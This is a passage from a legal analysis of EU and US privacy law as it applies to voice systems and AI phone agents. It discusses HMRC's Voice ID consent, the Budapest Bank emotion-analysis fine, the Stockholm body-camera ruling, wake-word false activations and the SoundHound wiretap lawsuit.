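A phone system that asks for consent has to process the caller's voice to get the answer, before the caller has agreed to anything. If all processing needed consent, a voice agent could never lawfully ask for it.

The solution is to separate the processing needed to ask for consent from the processing that the caller is asked to consent to. HMRC's *Debt Management and Banking Manual* describes two functions in its phone system. One recognises speech, so that callers can give a reference number and answer security questions. The other, Voice ID, compares the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. Recognising the word "yes" does not identify anyone, so it does not need explicit consent. It still needs a legal basis, but that basis can be something other than consent.

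The table lists the minimum that a request for a voiceprint seems to need, and the legal bases that could plausibly cover it at a tax authority and at a dental practice like the one in the earlier example.

| Step | Data needed | Tax authority | Dental practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the call | Number and time | Public task | Steps the caller asked for before a contract |
| Hear the answer | A second or two of sound, turned into "yes" or "no" | Public task | Steps the caller asked for before a contract |
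| Remember the answer | The answer, the time and the wording of the question | Legal duty to prove consent | Legal duty to prove consent |
| Make the voiceprint | Recordings of the voice and the template made from them | Explicit consent | Explicit consent |

Under the strict *Mousse* test, the contract basis would probably cover receiving the caller's voice but not storing the audio. It would not cover her husband talking in the background, so the practice might have to rely on legitimate interests for his voice.

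A keypad can remove most of the circularity, because callers can press 1 to agree or 2 to decline without the system processing their voices. Some callers can't easily use the keys, so a spoken answer should remain possible. The system should treat silence or an unclear reply as a refusal.

In HMRC's original script, the phrase that was supposed to show agreement was also the sample for the voiceprint, so a caller could not agree without handing over the data. The new message, as Thompson described it to MPs, still used the phrase for both purposes. It would be better to ask a separate yes-or-no question and start recording only after a "yes".

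The duty to prove consent, however, is a reason to record a spoken answer, because a recording is the strongest proof of it. A log entry is less intrusive but weaker evidence, since the operator writes it. One reasonable compromise is to keep a short recording of a "yes" but only note a "no" on the account. A caller who says "yes" has already agreed to a voiceprint, so the recording adds little intrusion. Without a note of the refusal, the system would ask again on every call, as HMRC's did.

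A system cannot use a caller's voice to find out whether she has already consented to voice recognition, because it would have to analyse the voice first. HMRC avoids this problem by asking callers who they are and comparing their voices only with that person's voiceprint. But if a man rings about his wife's account and says her pass phrase, the system analyses his voice even though he never enrolled. He can avoid the analysis only if the system first warns callers that it will analyse the phrase and offers security questions instead.

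### Agreeing to a conversation nobody can foresee

HMRC was asking about a single operation, which it could have explained in two sentences. A conversation with an AI agent is much more open. The mother who rings the dentist to move an appointment may go on to mention a diagnosis, a debt or her husband's new job. The agent may look up records that nobody listed in advance, as in Berrick's example of the sales forecast, and may infer things that nobody said. An operator that asks for consent at the start can describe all this so broadly that the consent isn't specific, or describe something narrow that the agent may exceed within minutes. On this view the caller cannot give informed consent, because the operator does not know in advance what the agent will collect or infer.

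I don't think this objection holds for all conversations. Under the GDPR, people agree to purposes, not to the words they will say. The mother can understand "we will record this call to check the booking if there is a dispute" without knowing what she will say next. The objection is much stronger when the agent can choose new purposes or draw new inferences during the conversation, because then the purpose is not settled when she agrees.

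An agent could ask for consent in stages, with a new request each time it wants to do something the caller has not agreed to. HMRC's new enrolment is a simple version of this, since HMRC asks about the voiceprint only when it is ready to make one. In a longer conversation, callers who hear many requests may agree to all of them just to get on, and a caller who is ten minutes into a booking has more to lose by refusing than she had at the start. The agent also has to recognise when it needs new consent. That is feasible before a tool call, which is a separate step that a program can intercept, but harder for an inference that a model makes while it listens.

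Another reply is to set limits that consent cannot lift. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines state that consent does not make it legitimate to collect data that are unnecessary for the purpose, or to process data in a fundamentally unfair way. If the dental practice does not need an estimate of the caller's income to book a check-up, her consent does not justify making one. Such limits protect people who agree without listening, and HMRC's figures suggest there may be many of them. The limits work only if regulators are willing to question how operators word their purposes, as the Court did in *Mousse*.

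The operator could also rely on a different legal basis and not ask at all. This is more honest when the caller has no real choice, and it does not require anyone to foresee the whole conversation. But the operator then makes the first judgement about what is justified, and the caller loses a veto. A caller who withdraws consent can generally have the data deleted. Where HMRC instead relies on needing the data for a public task, the caller can object, but HMRC may be entitled to keep the data. A different basis under Article 6 would not have been enough for the voiceprints, because HMRC would still have needed an exception under Article 9.

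Consent therefore seems best suited to optional extras, such as a voiceprint, that an operator can describe in a sentence and a caller can refuse without losing the service. For the conversation itself, strict limits on what the agent may collect probably protect callers better than asking for consent at the start, since most people would agree just to get the appointment they need.

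## Guessing callers' emotions: the Budapest Bank decision

Companies that do not want to ask for consent often rely on legitimate interests, another legal basis. A bank or a dental practice can use it, but public authorities such as HMRC cannot use it for their official tasks. Budapest Bank relied on it to estimate the emotions of people who rang its customer service line. In February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority, the NAIH, fined the bank HUF 250 million, about EUR 650,000.

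### From the call to the call-back

The authority's own summary of the case, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a routine that ran every day:

1. The bank recorded all customer service calls.
2. Each night, software went through the new recordings, found keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state.
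3. The software ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry.
4. Employees chose people from the list, and customer service rang them to ask what was wrong.
5. The results stayed in the system with the recording for 45 days.

The law firm Lewis Silkin says the software analysed the speed, volume and tone of speech, silences, and moments when two people talked over each other. The bank also used the results to rate its own staff, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice recording analysis*. So the software analysed employees' voices too, and they could hardly end their calls to avoid it.

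Callers knew they were speaking to the bank, but may have had no idea that software would assess their mood that night. The bank's privacy notice mentioned recording for quality assurance and complaint prevention, but contained nothing of substance about voice analysis. The authority examined the period from May 2018 to September 2021.

### The authority's findings

The authority learned of the analysis during a different case and opened its own investigation. The bank admitted that it had not told callers. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank's reason was that an explanation would make the greeting too long.

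This is a weak excuse. "We record calls, and software estimates your mood so that we can ring back unhappy customers. Press 9 to refuse" takes about eight seconds to say. The software also ran at night, so the bank had hours to send a text message with more detail and a second chance to refuse. That could have kept the greeting short, though the bank would still have needed one because the GDPR requires controllers to inform people when they collect the data.

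Budapest Bank also had no way to carry out an objection, because it could not technically exclude anyone from the analysis, and it knew this when it planned the system. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing that rests on legitimate interests or on a public task. The person gives reasons from their own situation, and the controller must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override them or needs the data for legal claims. If the purpose is direct marketing, the controller must always stop. Controllers must tell people about this right clearly, and separately from other information, no later than their first communication with them. The authority treated the bank's call-backs as marketing because the bank wanted to keep its customers, so callers should have had the unconditional right to object.

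The bank had assessed its legitimate interests in writing, but in practice it did not provide the protections it listed, notice and objection. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), the assessment combined two interests, retaining customers and making operations more efficient, without separating the processing that each required. The bank's data protection impact assessment, the risk study that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, concluded that the risk was high but did not examine whether the call analysis was proportionate or offer real solutions.

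The authority also rejected the bank's claim that the system held no identifiable personal data, because each call had a unique number that led back to a customer. The bank argued that the software made no automated decisions, since employees chose whom to ring, but the authority held that a ranking which influences those employees is enough. Lewis Silkin found this reading of Article 22 worrying because the article concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of Justice moved towards the authority's view in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. However, a decision must affect the person significantly to fall under Article 22, and it is doubtful that a call from customer service does. The authority did not find that the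 bank had breached Article 22.

Besides the fine, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing callers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. The authority did not hold that using AI was unlawful in itself. As of May 2026, the fine was still the highest in Hungary for a GDPR breach, and was more than twice the HUF 98 million in fines that the authority imposed in all of 2025.

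### Legitimate interests as a three-step test

In its 2023 ruling on Meta, Facebook's owner (C-252/21), the Court of Justice set three conditions for processing personal data under Article 6(1)(f). There must be a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people whose data is processed must not override it. Processing that fails any of these conditions cannot rely on Article 6(1)(f).

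**Interest.** The EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interests, issued for consultation in October 2024, require an interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time rather than speculative. Keeping customers easily qualifies. But under the *Mousse* ruling, a controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it tells people which interest it is pursuing when it collects their data. On that reading, Budapest Bank's silence would have been enough to defeat its case, however good its reasons for the analysis.

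The general necessity rule from *Mousse* applies here, and the bank had a less intrusive option. It could have asked callers at the end of the call whether they were satisfied, and rung back those who were not. Some unhappy callers would skip the question, so the bank could argue that software finds customers a survey would miss.

That argument depends on the software working, and the authority doubted that it did. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* reports that the authority stressed how poorly the software predicted emotions. If software cannot tell anger from a bad phone line, it is not necessary for finding angry customers. HearSay's uneven results for other traits are a reason to ask any operator for evidence that its software works. More accurate software would strengthen the argument for necessity, but accuracy alone would not settle the case,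 because the software would also intrude more by giving the operator a correct record of how each caller felt.

**Balance.** The controller must weigh its interest against the effect on people, and the outcome depends heavily on what those people can reasonably expect. In the Meta case, the Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect its operator to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Under the EDPB's guidelines, neither common industry practice nor a sentence in a privacy notice is enough by itself to make a practice reasonably expected. A notice is required, but an operator that announces mood analysis still has to show that the analysis is fair to callers.

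Under the guidelines, safeguards that the GDPR already requires also don't help a controller tip the balance. Only additional measures can do that, such as deleting scores within minutes or letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. Budapest Bank cited a notice and a right to object as its safeguards. Neither existed, and even if they had, they would have added little to its side of the balance because the bank already owed them to callers.

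Expectations change with practice, like the norms in Nissenbaum's theory, and the guidelines can only partly prevent companies from benefiting from a habit those companies created. What people say when asked directly may be better evidence than what they have got used to.

### Angry callers, callers in crisis and callers who might buy

The same software could serve other purposes, and the test gives different answers for them.

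Suppose first that the bank's system listens during the call and sends angry people straight to an experienced adviser. The bank has a sound interest in doing this, and the caller may benefit. The system could also delete the anger score as soon as it had transferred the call, which would be much better than keeping it for 45 days. But the bank could instead ask callers to press 2 for a complaint, or let its staff transfer them. If callers make spoken requests, the system could identify most of these calls by searching a transcript for phrases such as "complaint" or "close my account", which callers chose to say to the bank. Live emotion analysis therefore probably fails the necessity test in most call centres. It may also be less fair than a keypad menu, because somebody who calmly explains that their card has been stolen would wait behind somebody shouting about a small fee.

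Live analysis also removes the hours between a call and the bank's overnight analysis, when a caller could have objected. The operator would have to announce the analysis and let callers opt out before it starts, so the explanation would belong in the greeting, which Budapest Bank wanted to keep short.

Detecting that a caller is in crisis is easier to justify. According to DLA Piper, the authority accepted that AI might assess emotions in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as certain cases of patient treatment. The benefit depends heavily on who else is listening. Software may add little on a counselling line, where a trained human is likely to notice that a caller is in danger. It matters more when an AI agent answers a clinic's phone at three in the morning, because no one else is there to notice.

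Most callers are not in crisis, though, and the system has to analyse all of them to find the few who are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 callers in every 10,000 are in danger, and that a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one flag in 57 would be correct. That many false alarms might be acceptable if a flag only led the agent to ask whether the caller was safe and offer to connect them to a person, but not if it sent the police to the caller's home or stayed on their medical record.

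A conclusion that someone is suicidal is also health data, so the operator needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legitimate interest. A clinic may be able to use the exception for care under a professional duty of secrecy. The exception for vital interests applies only to people who are physically or legally unable to consent. A bank would find it hard to use either exception, but it could still train its agent to respond to what callers say and to transfer them to a human if they say they cannot go on.

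The third variant is ranking callers for sales. The GDPR's recitals accept that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but the balancing test is harder to pass. Someone who rings about an overdraft does not expect the bank to judge from a tremor in her voice that she might accept an expensive loan, and the Court rejected similarly unexpected processing by Meta. The software would also be most useful to the sales team when callers were most vulnerable. Any caller could stop the processing by objecting, because it is marketing, and many would if the bank gave them a proper chance. Consent is the only realistic basis, but few callers would probably give it if the bank described the ranking honestly.

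All of this comes from data protection law. The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to tell people about emotion recognition.

### How the Digital Omnibus would change the test

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would add provisions on AI to the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the main one, a new Article 88c, would recognise the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. Controllers would have to show safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

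Most of the public argument has been about training AI models on personal data. The word "operation" matters more to somebody who calls a bank or a dentist, because it could cover an agent's handling of every call.

The member states at first rejected the article in their compromise text of April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. A version was back by October. Ambassadors discussed a draft on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

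According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the agreed text, the article, now numbered 88bis, would let controllers process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. Article 6(1)(f) would still require them to weigh those interests against people's rights. Special category data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if it could not, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

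The Austrian privacy group noyb reads the article very differently. It argues in *AI* (2026) that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, because the law would assume that the company's interest prevails. This would cover people who had never been customers of an AI company and posts they wrote decades ago. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls the change "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans".

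The two accounts disagree about whether the third step still applies. If KIberblick is right, Article 88bis would have helped Budapest Bank little, because the bank would still have failed on notice, objection and balance. If noyb is right, the bank would have started with a presumption in its favour, which callers or the authority would have had to overturn. KIberblick's reading fits the reference to Article 6(1)(f) better. But a company in a dispute would certainly argue that lawmakers must have meant the new article to change something, and courts might take years to settle the question.

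KIberblick and noyb also differ on objections. KIberblick reads the Council's text as applying the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That would be new, because Article 21 now covers only public tasks and legitimate interests. According to noyb, the text merely repeats a right that people already have. Either way, the Council seems to have dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. The Commission's version would have better protected a caller who did not want a bank to analyse her mood, because a controller can answer an ordinary objection under Article 21 by arguing that it has compelling grounds to continue.

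Supporters' arguments are mainly about legal certainty and competition. Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, and the new article would end a dispute about whether they may. White reports that Irish ministers, who led the Council's negotiations, told the press that the package would cut compliance costs and encourage innovation while keeping high standards. Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. These arguments support making training easier, but they offer much less reason to make it easier for a phone agent to justify what it infers from a caller.

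Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia also objected because they thought a special rule for AI would break the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real people's data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, though Germany's complaints were largely about trade secrets and cookies. This may be why noyb still counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article.

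The Commission also proposed to relax the duty to inform people. A controller could skip most of the notice if it had a clear and limited relationship with the person, its activity was not data-intensive, and it had good reason to think the person already knew who it was and why it wanted the data. This exemption would not apply to high-risk processing, so it would not have helped Budapest Bank, which had itself assessed the analysis as high-risk. A dental practice that takes bookings by hand might well qualify, but it might lose the exemption once it sent its calls to an outside AI supplier, because the proposal also excludes controllers that pass data to other recipients.

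None of this is law yet. In Parliament, Salla shares responsibility for the file with Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat who says she will accept no compromises on data protection. In early October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their draft. On 19 November a coalition including the French human rights league (LDH) urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

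Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. In March 2026, EU leaders asked for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Lawmakers will miss that deadline, and Ireland's Council presidency will end before the negotiations start.

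## Recording that starts before notice: Stockholm's body cameras and wake-word assistants

Budapest Bank never told its callers about the analysis, while Stockholm's public transport company, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik (SL), told some passengers that it was filming them, but only after it had started. On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in SL's dispute with the Swedish data protection authority, the IMY, on when people must be told that they are being recorded. Voice assistants raise the same question because they process sound before anyone has spoken to them.

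### One minute of everybody

SL gave body cameras to between four and ten ticket inspectors in December 2018, as a trial in the metro. It later made the scheme permanent, with about 55 inspectors wearing cameras on a weekday across the whole network. The cameras ran for the entire shift, recording picture and sound into a rolling buffer that constantly overwrote itself. The buffer held two minutes at first and one minute from October 2019. When an inspector pressed a button, the camera saved the minute before the press and kept recording. Inspectors had to press it whenever they issued a penalty fare or faced a threat.

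The IMY fined SL 16 million kronor, about €1.4 million, in its June 2021 decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. SL relied on legitimate interests and argued that its purposes overlapped too much to separate, but the authority separated them.

The first was protecting inspectors. The authority accepted that SL could record a threatening incident, with sound, because most of the abuse was verbal. It also accepted some recording from before the button press, since an inspector can't tell when an argument will turn nasty. But keeping the minute before the press, with everyone who walked past, including children, was far more than this required. The authority would have accepted at most 15 seconds in this case. SL credited the cameras with a fall in serious incidents from nine in 2019 to five in the first eleven months of 2020. The numbers are too small to support that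 claim, and the pandemic had halted systematic inspections for part of 2020.

The cameras' other purpose was to prove who had received a penalty fare. SL said that about 90% of passengers showed identification to an inspector with a camera, compared with 60% otherwise. The authority answered that a still image would have been enough, without sound or the preceding minute of footage. It fined SL 16 million kronor, of which eight million was for this purpose, four million for the buffer and four million for poor notice.

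At first, SL told passengers about the cameras only on the payment slip for a penalty fare. Later, inspectors wore a badge seven centimetres wide with a picture of a camera and the words "Kroppskamera/Body Camera". A passenger might see it only once the camera was filming, and bystanders might not see it at all. The badge also did not mention sound recording. IMY's *Unlawful use of body cams in Stockholm’s public transport* (2021) calls this omission serious because passengers would not reasonably expect anyone to record their conversations. IMY wanted signs that people could read before entering an area where inspectors used cameras. SL overwrote most of the footage within a minute, but IMY still required notice because the GDPR has no exemption for brief processing.

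### The argument about indirect collection

Article 13 of the GDPR covers data "collected from the data subject", meaning the person the data are about, and requires the controller to inform that person when it obtains the data. The only general exception is for people who already have the information. Article 14 covers data that the controller did not obtain from the person. It gives the controller a reasonable period, at most a month, to inform the person, and excuses it from doing so if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

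SL therefore had good reason to argue that its cameras collected data indirectly. A lower court upheld the fine, but in January 2023 Stockholm's administrative court of appeal set aside the part about notice. The appeal court read "collected from the data subject" as requiring a deliberate act by the person, which passengers don't perform when they walk past a camera. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court then referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

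According to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*, SL and the Danish government pointed out that Article 13 requires controllers to tell people whether they must provide the data and what happens if they refuse, which makes little sense for somebody on film. Article 14 requires controllers to list the categories of data they hold and Article 13 does not, so SL inferred that Article 13 assumes people already know what they handed over.

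These are decent textual arguments. Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court, answered that controllers have to explain the consequences of refusing only in some cases. Article 14 requires controllers to state the categories of data because they have had no contact with the person. She also thought SL had the logic backwards, since Article 13 is what makes the controller tell people about the collection. If the article applied only to people who already knew, a controller could avoid it by not telling anyone.

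The Court agreed that the source of the data decides which article applies. Data obtained by observing a person come directly from that person, even if they do nothing and know nothing about it. According to the CJEU's press release *GDPR* (2025), Article 14 applies only when the controller is not in direct contact with the person and obtains the data from another source. If Article 14 applied to the body cameras, the judges reasoned, a passenger would receive no information at the time of collection, which would risk "hidden surveillance practices" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *A CJEU holiday gift*, 2025). The case went back to the Swedish court, which must decide it on that basis, according to Pingen's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (2026).

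The Court accepted notice in layers, so inspectors do not have to recite a privacy policy to every passenger. The most important information can go on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach, such as a website. The first layer should state that recording is taking place, who is responsible and why. The second can cover the legal basis, the storage period, the recipients and the person's rights. The IMY had also said that the first layer should include whatever would surprise people, which in SL's case was the sound recording.

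### From a camera to an agent that listens

The CJEU's formal answer in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026) covers only body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on public transport. But the reasoning does not depend on pictures, and SL's cameras recorded sound too. *CJEU says observed personal data is collected directly from the data subject* (Nonnemann) extends the reasoning to smart devices and wearables, and *Cameras just became a transparency problem* (Fritz and Pfleger, 2025) includes smart glasses and vehicle cameras. These are lawyers' and consultants' opinions, though it is hard to see how a court could treat a microphone differently from a camera that also records sound.

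Applied to the call to the dental practice, the ruling divides the data by source. The last column gives the latest time for notice.

| Data | Source | Article | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's voice and pauses | Her | 13 | When the agent starts processing sound |
| The husband's question in the background | Him | 13 | The same moment, though he can't hear the greeting |
| Tom's cough | Tom | 13 | The same moment, in practice through his mother |
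| Tom's temperature, as she reports it | His mother | 14 | Within a month at most |
| A bought-in data feed about the mother | Another company | 14 | Within a month at most, and arguably during the call if the agent uses it to talk to her |

The mother is the easiest person to notify. The greeting can serve as the warning sign by naming the practice and the purpose and offering details on request, and it can also disclose that she is talking to an AI. In the example, however, sound arrived at second 1, before the greeting began at second 3. The practice could discard everything before the end of the greeting, but many agents listen while they speak so that callers can interrupt them. One solution is to measure only loudness during the greeting, which is enough to detect an interruption, and to start transcribing afterwards. An operator that recorded from second 0 and promised to delete the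 recording if the caller objected would be in SL's position, because it would store sound in a buffer before giving notice.

Article 13 has no exception for disproportionate effort, and nobody can give the husband notice. The practice might argue that it cannot identify him, but a patient's record may well name her husband. So the practical way to comply is to avoid keeping his voice, for instance by filtering out background speech before it reaches the transcript. This asks a lot of a dentist, but less of the companies that build phone agents, which could filter by default.

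### Are inferences collected?

The table leaves out the estimate of the mother's mood or age, which the software generates rather than collects in the ordinary sense. In a Hungarian case about Covid certificates (C-169/23), the Court held in November 2024 that an exception in Article 14 also covered data that a controller had generated itself. This suggests the practice could wait up to a month before telling the mother about its estimate.

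The Stockholm judgment supports the opposite view. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026), the Court explained that Article 14 covers data that the controller generates from what third parties have supplied. An estimate made from the mother's own voice would then seem to fall under Article 13, as the voice itself does. The Court did not need to decide this because the dispute was about recordings.

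The choice of article affects timing less than it seems to. Article 13 requires the controller to state its purposes when it collects the voice data, and to inform the person again before using the data for a new purpose. Estimating mood to decide how to treat a caller is a purpose, so the practice must tell the caller about it in the greeting or later, before it runs the analysis.

Article 14 would entitle her to a more informative notice, because it requires the practice to list the categories of data it holds. Under Article 13, the practice could announce that it processes calls "to tailor our service", and she would have to request a copy of her data to find the age estimate. A regulator might well find that announcement too vague, as the Hungarian authority found Budapest Bank's notice, but she would have to complain first and would have little reason to.

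### How a wake word works

A phone agent starts listening when somebody calls it. A smart speaker or a pair of smart glasses has no such event, so its makers use a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". To detect that word, the device has to process all the sound that comes before it.

Apple's Siri Team described its system in *Hey Siri* (2017). A low-power processor receives the microphone signal all the time and runs a small neural network on it. The network looks at about 0.2 seconds of sound at once and gives a score for each of the speech sounds in the phrase. The software then adds up the scores to see whether the sounds came in the right order, with this rule:

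F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) ] + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the running score for having reached the i-th sound of the phrase at time t, and q(i, t) is the network's score for that sound at that time. The two terms in brackets cover staying on the same sound, with penalty s, and moving on from the previous sound, with penalty m. If the score for the last sound passes a threshold, the main processor wakes and checks the same audio with a larger network. The device starts sending audio to a server only if that check succeeds, and the server can then check the phrase once more.

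Until a voice assistant detects its wake word, it keeps audio in a rolling buffer on the device. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample takes up 32 kilobytes a second. A two-second buffer would hold 64 kilobytes, while a device that streamed everything would send about 2.8 gigabytes a day. The wake word is therefore a form of data minimisation. The detector tests for one phrase, the device discards the sound within seconds, and the manufacturer receives no audio from a home where nobody says the phrase.

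SL's buffer looks similar to a wake-word assistant's but did much less to protect people. It was at least thirty times as long as a two-second buffer, and SL owned the cameras and instructed inspectors to press the button for every penalty fare. A wake-word buffer only needs to hold the phrase and a small margin, so its purpose limits its length. The IMY wanted roughly the same for SL's cameras when it proposed 15 seconds. However, a wake-word detector makes mistakes that an inspector with a button would not.

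The wake word also protects nobody after it triggers the device, which then sends everything it picks up to the server, including other people's voices, until it detects the end of the request. Some assistants keep listening for several seconds after an answer so that the user can ask a follow-up question. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let users of certain Echo speakers have requests processed on the device, without sending the recordings to Amazon. An agent meant to help without being asked, by remembering conversations or taking notes in meetings, can't use a wake word because its task covers everything said around it.

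### How often devices wake by mistake

Raising the threshold makes the device ignore its owner more often, while lowering it makes the device wake more often for words that merely resemble the wake phrase. Owners notice at once when the device ignores them but may never notice a short accidental recording, so a manufacturer that adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will tend to set it too low.

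Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured the second error in *When Speakers Are All Ears*. They placed smart speakers with different assistants near a loudspeaker and played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, twice, in the United States and in Britain. They filmed the speakers to see when their lights came on, monitored network traffic and checked the recordings in the cloud accounts. They used the subtitles to exclude moments when an actor said the wake word.

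Researchers who played television dialogue to wake-word assistants observed up to 0.95 mistaken activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. Most were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a sentence or two. The researchers found no evidence of constant recording. The two rates imply dense dialogue of about 6,600 words an hour, so an ordinary household would probably see fewer mistaken activations an hour. Television actors also speak more clearly than a family in a kitchen, but it isn't obvious whether that raises or lowers the rate.

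In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers, including German and Chinese products, and found more than a thousand sounds that trigger them. "Unacceptable" and "election" could both wake Alexa. They also found that when the server's extra check rejects a phrase, the assistant stays silent and its light goes out, but the manufacturer has already received a few seconds of audio.

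Both studies are six years old and predate the speech models now in use, so their rates are out of date, and current devices may well do better. But even a low rate can produce many recordings, because so many people own these devices. If ten million devices each woke by mistake once a week, manufacturers would receive about 1.4 million unintended recordings a day.

Checking who is speaking can reduce the errors. Apple's phones compare the voice that says the phrase with a profile of the owner's voice, made during set-up and kept on the device, and ignore other speakers. This keeps guests from waking the phone by accident, but it requires collecting more sensitive data, a voiceprint, from the owner, who at least has the chance to agree.

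### The rule on access to a person's device

A second European law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies to speakers, phones and glasses. Article 5(3), best known for cookie banners, requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or gains access to information already stored there, to get the user's consent after clearly informing them. Consent isn't needed if the storage or access is only for transmitting a communication or is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Because the rule protects the device itself, it applies whether or not the information is personal data. It would not cover the dental practice's agent, which runs on the practice's or its supplier's servers and reads nothing from the mother's phone.

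The EDPB applied the rule to voice assistants in *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021). A provider needs no consent under Article 5(3) to carry out a user's request, but it does need consent to access the device for other purposes, such as profiling. Under the guidelines, providers of devices without screens still have to inform people, and the EDPB encourages them to do so by voice.

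An accidental activation fits badly into this scheme because nobody has requested anything, so the exemption for requested services seems not to apply, and a sound that merely resembles a wake word cannot be consent. The EDPB says that a provider that learns it has processed data by accident should check whether it has a valid legal basis for each purpose and otherwise delete the data. That is sensible, but the provider must first learn of the accident, and the most direct way is for somebody to listen to the recording. It would be better for the server to delete the audio automatically whenever its own check rejects the phrase.

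Article 5(3) also does little to protect bystanders. It requires the consent of the device's subscriber or user, and a guest whose voice the speaker picks up is neither, so her protection has to come from the GDPR. If the Stockholm reasoning covers microphones, the manufacturer collects her voice directly and must give her notice at that moment, though a light on a speaker across the room is a worse notice than SL's badge.

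### The lawsuits over assistants

In July 2019 a contractor who reviewed Siri recordings told the *Guardian* that reviewers regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex after accidental activations. Apple apologised and made human review optional. Siri users sued, and Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025, with up to $20 per device for owners. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both sums are small for companies of that size. Both companies denied wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish how often the assistants activated by mistake or whether such recordings broke the law.

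Smart glasses use the same design outside the home. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports an October 2026 complaint in a California federal court. The plaintiff, who hopes to represent other users, alleges that his Meta glasses recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the trigger words. No court has tested the allegation.

If the recordings exist, the detector may have mistaken another phrase for the wake words, which is the known weakness of these systems and one that a higher threshold would reduce. Or the glasses may have sent audio without any trigger, in which case the wake word did not limit collection at all. Researchers could tell these apart with much the same method as Dubois and colleagues, by playing speech without the wake words near the glasses, repeating the passages that set them off, and watching the network traffic.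 The plaintiff owns the glasses and can look for recordings in his account, but the people he was talking to have no account to check.

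## When an AI answers the phone: the SoundHound lawsuit and the EU disclosure rule

Someone who phones a restaurant and reaches an AI agent often reads out a card number, but may not know that they are talking to software or which company runs it. American callers have begun to sue over such calls under laws written to stop telephone wiretapping. In the European Union, a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026 requires such agents to disclose that they are AI. The wiretapping laws and the EU rule protect callers against different things, and neither does much to limit what the agent collects.

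### A call to Chipotle

*Thompson v. SoundHound AI* began in 2026 in Alameda County Superior Court, California. SoundHound sells a phone agent called "Smart Ordering" to several restaurant chains, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The plaintiff says she called a Chipotle restaurant and SoundHound's agent answered.

The lawyers Bleicher and Landis (2026) summarise her allegations in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. She alleges that the agent transcribed the call as she spoke and took her name and credit card details, and that SoundHound kept the information to improve its AI models and shared call data with outside contractors. She says she heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but nothing about SoundHound or about training AI. She has yet to prove these allegations, and Bleicher and Landis, writing on 22 October 2026, report no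 ruling in the case.

She cites SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services and shares some information with data partners. This supports her argument that SoundHound was listening for its own benefit as well as Chipotle's. Companies usually cite such policies to show that people had notice, but a Chipotle customer had no reason to look for the policy of a company she had not heard of.

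The lawsuit relies mainly on three provisions of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA):

- Section 631 prohibits tapping a telephone line, and reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. It also prohibits using what was learned, and helping somebody else do any of these things.
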